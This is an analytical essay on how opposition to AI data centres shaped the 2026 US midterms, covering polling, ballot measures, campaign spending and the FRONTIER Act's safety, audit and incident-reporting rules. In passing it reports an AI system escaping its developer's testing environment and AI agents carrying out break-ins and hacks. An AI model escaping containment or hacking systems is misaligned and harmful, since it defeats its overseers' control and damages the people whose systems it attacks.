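Pew supplied those subjects, so the table can't show what people would have raised themselves. A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, described in an article republished by Talking Points Memo, asked people to explain their views in their own words. Of those surveyed, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. The most common reason was the environment, cited by 28% of respondents, including one who worried that a data centre would drain the region's water. Another 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise and the look of the buildings, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies that make it.

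Catastrophic risk therefore accounts for at most a small part of the reasons people gave. The 13% is a broad category that could include people who fear for their jobs or dislike technology billionaires, although one respondent did want AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". People don't always state all their motives, and they may find it easier to tell a pollster about noise than about human extinction. But other evidence also suggests that catastrophic risk was a minor concern.

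Annenberg's evidence is the most persuasive, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Between its spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but the shares who expected AI to harm the country, or thought the government had regulated it too little, hardly changed. This suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition. Opposition also differed little between people who had not used AI in the past month (64%) and those who used it often (60%), although 54% of the non-users expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of the frequent users.

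One experiment suggests that distrust of AI and opposition to data centres are partly connected. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, only 38% chose the ban. The proposed rules did not cover water or electricity bills, so some opponents seem to care about how companies develop AI. But the package also included retraining for workers, and people often prefer a compromise to a ban regardless of its contents.

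#### Electricity bills

Half of Pew's respondents thought data centres were bad for home energy costs, and one person in the August survey said local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre arrived. Such beliefs and anecdotes are poor evidence of how much a data centre adds to bills, because fuel prices, storms and ageing power lines also raise bills.

The worry about higher bills is still reasonable, because a utility that builds new lines and power stations for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers, including households that didn't need them. If the data centre pays for its own connection and contributes to the upkeep of the existing grid, other customers' bills could fall. The effect depends on the contract and on state regulators, so it will differ from place to place.

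#### Bans and pauses

Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data-centre construction, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze several pending projects until they had been audited.

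The number of local restrictions is a better measure of public anger than of lost computing power. A county can ban data centres that nobody had planned to build there, and a developer turned away by one county may build in the next. State-wide pauses are harder to avoid, and a freeze on projects already under way in Texas delays them even if every project eventually passes its audit.

### How the administration answered

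The race argument is stronger against data-centre bans than against safety plans. Computing power is America's largest advantage over China, and America would eventually lose it if it stopped building data centres. Publishing a safety plan does not reduce the supply of chips. Local refusals to allow data centres would have to become very common before they reduced national computing power by much, but they were becoming more common in 2026.

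Trump had less power over the problem than his speeches implied. His July 2025 order sped up federal permits for data centres, but local governments usually decide how land is used, and state regulators oversee household electricity prices. His December order sought to have Congress preempt state AI laws, but not state rules on data centres. He therefore had to persuade communities to accept data centres, but he insulted those that refused.

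In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) discusses this remark alongside his party's troubles in the campaign. He also linked refusal to crime and "squalor". These remarks were about money and did not mention China. In September he combined the two arguments, writing that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres.

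Trump treated the two as one conspiracy, which grouped a farmer worried about a well with a researcher worried about superintelligence. The farmer may have no opinion on frontier models and may agree with Trump about China. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan would not protect the well. Addressing the farmer's complaint would take a different site, a cooling system that uses less water or a better contract with the utility, and none of these would slow the development of a model by much.

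#### Jobs and tax revenue

The case for building data centres is stronger than Trump made it sound. Voters who favoured local data centres in a Fox News poll cited jobs, economic growth and tax revenue. Labour unions have generally been friendlier to the projects than the public has, because construction brings steady work at good wages. A data centre can also pay a lot of local tax while adding no children to the schools and little traffic to the roads. Pew's respondents seem to have given the economic benefits some weight, since fewer than a quarter thought data centres were mostly bad for jobs or tax revenue.

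Construction jobs at a data centre end when the building is finished, and the finished centre needs few staff for its size. The tax benefit also depends on what the state gave up to attract the project, because a town can't count on revenue that its state has agreed not to collect. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that builders had received tax breaks while voters paid higher electricity bills. Huynh had an interest in the election, but the point about tax breaks is fair.

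#### Republicans who moved away

Many Republicans distanced themselves from Trump on data centres before the election. In September, Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* described politicians of both parties as running from data centres while the President continued his support.

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early advocate of data centres, introduced legislation in 2026 to make their operators cover the electricity and water costs they added. His Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades, failed to pass. Husted's approach made more sense than Trump's, because it addressed the complaint about bills without stopping construction. It would have done little for people who objected to the noise or to losing farmland.

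Local officials had even less reason to follow the President. According to TechRadar, Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor who backed a local moratorium on data centres, said the issue was about the best use of land and natural resources and was neither Republican nor Democratic. Without drinking water, she said, "you don't have humans to use the data".

The August survey partly supports Vogel's view of voters. It found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. Opponents of the centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people unhappy with Trump for other reasons may have turned against the projects he praised, so the link doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote.

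In Congress the parties were much further apart on data centres. Newsweek scored every member's record on AI from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, though the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Republican members were thus going into the election with a record of supporting data centres, which about half of their voters did not want nearby.

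## November and December 2026: the midterm elections and what followed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 House seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans, leaving three seats unaccounted for, and a 56–44 Democratic majority in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30 and giving them their first majority of governors since 2011. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that three of the gains were in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Republicans had long held the office, and that the Democratic winners there had taken a hard line on data centres.

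Texas matters most to the race with China. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026) cites an estimate that the state has about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Its new governor, Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott, promised a moratorium on new data centres. She had dismissed Abbott's own pause on permits as a pause "in name only". A long halt in Texas could reduce the supply of computing power far more than any county's ban, though some analysts expected developers to build in other states instead.

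### What voters told the exit polls

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reports the results of NBC News' exit poll, which interviewed thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before it. Data centres were "crucial" to how 23% of voters chose in the congressional election and a "major" factor for another 33%. 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 57% expected AI mostly to hurt society.

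Other concerns scored much higher. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called corruption at least a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Voters rated each factor separately, so they could call all of them crucial. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports building them. The two results are compatible if many people cared about data centres but few put them first.

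It is also unclear how much of the 56% was about AI itself. Some news reports describe the question as about data centres, and others as about "AI and data centers". A voter who disliked the noise from a data centre and one who feared losing a job to AI could both have answered "crucial".

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This is compatible with Annenberg's finding that opposition to data centres rose during 2026 while fear of AI hardly changed, because the two opinions can be correlated in November even if growing fear of AI didn't cause the rise. CBS and NBC probably drew on the same interviews, as the big American networks usually share an exit poll, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

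### The ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and approved 40, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC cited by Free Press Journal. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Reason counted two defeats, and another tracker included more measures, though officials were still counting votes on some of them on election night.

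The measures differed a lot in strength. Some banned data centres or paused construction for a fixed time. Others limited energy use, required a public vote before construction, or only advised officials to act.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, a more lopsided result than public opinion itself. If three-quarters of voters oppose a local data centre and their opposition is spread fairly evenly, nearly every measure will pass. Campaigners also probably put these questions on the ballot where they expected to win. Still, the votes largely matched what people had told pollsters. The 40 measures are few compared with the 530 or more counties and municipalities that had already restricted construction.

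### Super PACs and advertising

Frontier developers and their leaders funded both sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, chiefly from Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned for a single set of national AI rules and warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. An opposing network, Public First, backed candidates from both parties who wanted safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

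Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The clearest example is South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million in AI money, among the largest sums of the cycle, but lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline." Newsweek describes this as one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

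The industry's opponents also spent heavily. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. It is hard to tell how effective either side's spending was, because donors often support candidates who are in danger of losing, and those candidates can do badly even if the money helped them.

The same problem affects an analysis, reported by Reason, in which Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that the issue no longer set the parties apart. But Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more likely to run these advertisements.

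### Whether AI cost Republicans seats

CBS News (2026) concluded from the exit poll that the vote was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that military action against Iran was a mistake. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed voters in all 50 states, found most of them exhausted and exasperated by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but CBS has much better evidence. With a president this unpopular and prices this high, Republicans would probably have lost many seats even if data centres had not been an issue.

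AI could still have made the defeat worse. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him over tax breaks for data-centre developers. High electricity bills are also part of the cost of living, so some voters who named prices as their main concern may have been thinking partly of data centres.

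The exit polls cannot show how large the effect was. They record what people say mattered to them, and a lifelong Democrat can call data centres crucial without having considered voting any other way. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. Smith estimates that 6% of Republicans voted for a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, and says that more of Trump's 2024 voters than Kamala Harris's stayed at home. So if data centres hurt Republicans, it may have been mostly because the party lost independents or because its supporters stayed at home, where exit polls don't interview them.

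#### Newsweek's 13 boosters

Newsweek reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, or 87%, were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. It inferred that the members keenest on AI were the most likely to lose, but this doesn't follow without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. If half of the winners were boosters, then boosters lost much more often than their colleagues, but if 87% were, they lost at the same rate.

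The share of boosters among the winners was probably high, because the average Republican in Congress already leaned towards "booster" on data centres. If 70% of House Republicans were boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, a random group of 15 of them would still include 13 or more boosters about one time in eight.

The 15 were also not a random group, because members who lose in a bad year for their party mostly come from closely divided districts, such as those of Brian Fitzpatrick in Pennsylvania and Thomas Kean Jr. in New Jersey, both on Newsweek's list. A fair comparison would match them with Republicans from similar districts who had sceptical scores. It would also use the full results, since Democrats had won 215 seats in 2024 and so gained at least 44, many more than Newsweek could count that morning. Newsweek also counted five defeated Republican senators, only two of whom had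 booster scores.

The vote is even weaker evidence of what people think about safety rules for frontier developers, because a town's voters can ban a building without having any view on whether OpenAI should hire an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for such rules was the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, the draft they had published in June.

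One of its Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, used the race with China to argue for it in two ways. In June, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, she said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. In July, after an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, she said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". The two statements are consistent if the problem is having many different sets of rules rather than having rules at all.

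The bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The duties grow with the company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Added duties |
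|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only by staff |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess safety continuously |

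California, New York and Illinois use only yearly revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The federal bill's test is based on spending, so it would cover a start-up that spends billions on models before it sells much, and exempt a company with large revenues that spends little on AI.

Under the bill, the auditor would check whether a company has followed its own plan, as in Illinois, while the verifier would check whether the plan and the company's precautions are good enough. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plans.

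The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This unusual definition is close to the cost-benefit reasoning that opponents of regulation often ask for, but it does not specify which benefits count. A company could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them. A verifier would then have to put a value on the American lead, which politicians have been unable to do.

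Developers would have to report more than they do in California. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would probably have counted. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the law.

The bill had some gaps. The Commerce official could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. Large developers would not have to publish a plan until at least a year after the bill became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

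#### Emergency orders

The bill licenses the verifiers and does not require developers to get permission to release a model. But if a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the model was dangerous. Without a renewal, the two orders together could stop a model for four and a half months, a large part of an American lead of six or seven months. The race argument applies most strongly to this provision, although the provision would affect only models that officials considered an immediate danger.

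The current system is arguably worse for companies, since Anthropic says it got little warning and no specific explanation when the Commerce Department acted against its models in June. Under the bill, the secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The company could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. Such an order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls as officials did in June, though an administration might still do so by giving a different reason.

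### From a ceiling to a floor

In exchange, Section 9(b) of the July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the provision's targets. States would have kept their general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for children and control over their own agencies' purchases.

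On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that replaced this clause with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also make companies report more safety incidents, disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

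It isn't always obvious which of two laws is more protective. A state law might require reports within 72 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows more time but also covers incidents without injuries. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, a question that Broadband Breakfast also raises.

A federal floor would also leave in place much of what the industry complains about, because companies would have to follow any stricter state law as well as the federal one. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said that preemption was not an aim in itself and that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that Congress could get there by matching the strongest state protections, since states would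 then have little reason to add more. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers the exchange. Butler's solution would suit companies that object to differing rules but not those that object to strict ones, so the industry's response would show which complaint matters more.

### Obernolte's plan for a vote before January

Republicans had one more chance to shape the law while they controlled the House. In September, Obernolte hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said the bill could then go to a floor vote in December with other parts of the June package, several of which the House Science Committee had already approved. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft's separate three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models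 drew the most opposition. Trahan's office said the ban would cover a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

The election made Obernolte's timetable much harder to keep. Democrats can write the bill themselves if they wait until January, so they have little reason to accept the original preemption clause in December. Trahan's new summary came out 16 days after the election.

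But Democrats can't pass the bill alone in January either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. With their current numbers, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Dropping Obernolte's preferred clause may therefore win over state legislators and safety groups but lose Republican votes that the bill needs.

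None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed, thought Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He also planned to reintroduce his bill in Utah, where legislators were considering whether to add mandatory audits.

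### The new Congress

In November House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its more than two dozen members want to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to help write bills. When an AI system fails or is hacked, the caucus will also try to find out quickly what happened, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a committee with subpoena power, it cannot make a company answer.

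Democrats had not decided which committee would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many competing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu wanted to require developers to be able to shut down their systems, as California's legislators had tried to do in 2024 with SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and had just won a seat in the House, proposed federal safety standards with independent checks. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wanted victims of hacking by AI agents to be able to sue. This would strengthen liability, which David Sacks had said already kept companies careful.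 Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

Members of both parties agreed more easily on household electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and have the federal energy regulator protect households from the costs that data centres add to the grid. The bill would address one of the main local complaints about data centres without stopping their construction.

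### The administration after the election

Trump did not change his position on safety rules after the defeat. In early December his order against state AI laws, his request that Congress preempt them and his voluntary testing scheme were all still in place. He also kept backing data centres. Days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that built them overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. If many American communities refuse data centres, though, such a penalty could leave companies with fewer places to build.

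In November Trump and JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that Huang had resigned after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and that he got the job back 11 days later. Democratic senators promised to investigate why Trump had intervened. The episode strengthened the push in both parties for tighter chip controls in the defence bill.

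The clearest departure from the race argument came from the National Security Agency. The New York Times reported in early December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

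The request covered only one field of research, so it was much narrower than the slowdown Dario Amodei had proposed in September, but the reasoning was similar. American companies were ahead, their lead had produced something dangerous, and officials wanted time to protect the systems at risk before anyone went further. Officials could defend treating the two proposals differently by arguing that a pause in publishing or extending attacks protects American networks immediately, while the benefits of slowing AI in general are less certain.

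The usual objection applies here too, since researchers in China could find the same weaknesses while the Americans wait. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a version of it that month, arguing for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Trump had treated that possibility as decisive when Amodei asked for a slowdown, but the NSA evidently thought a pause was worth the risk.
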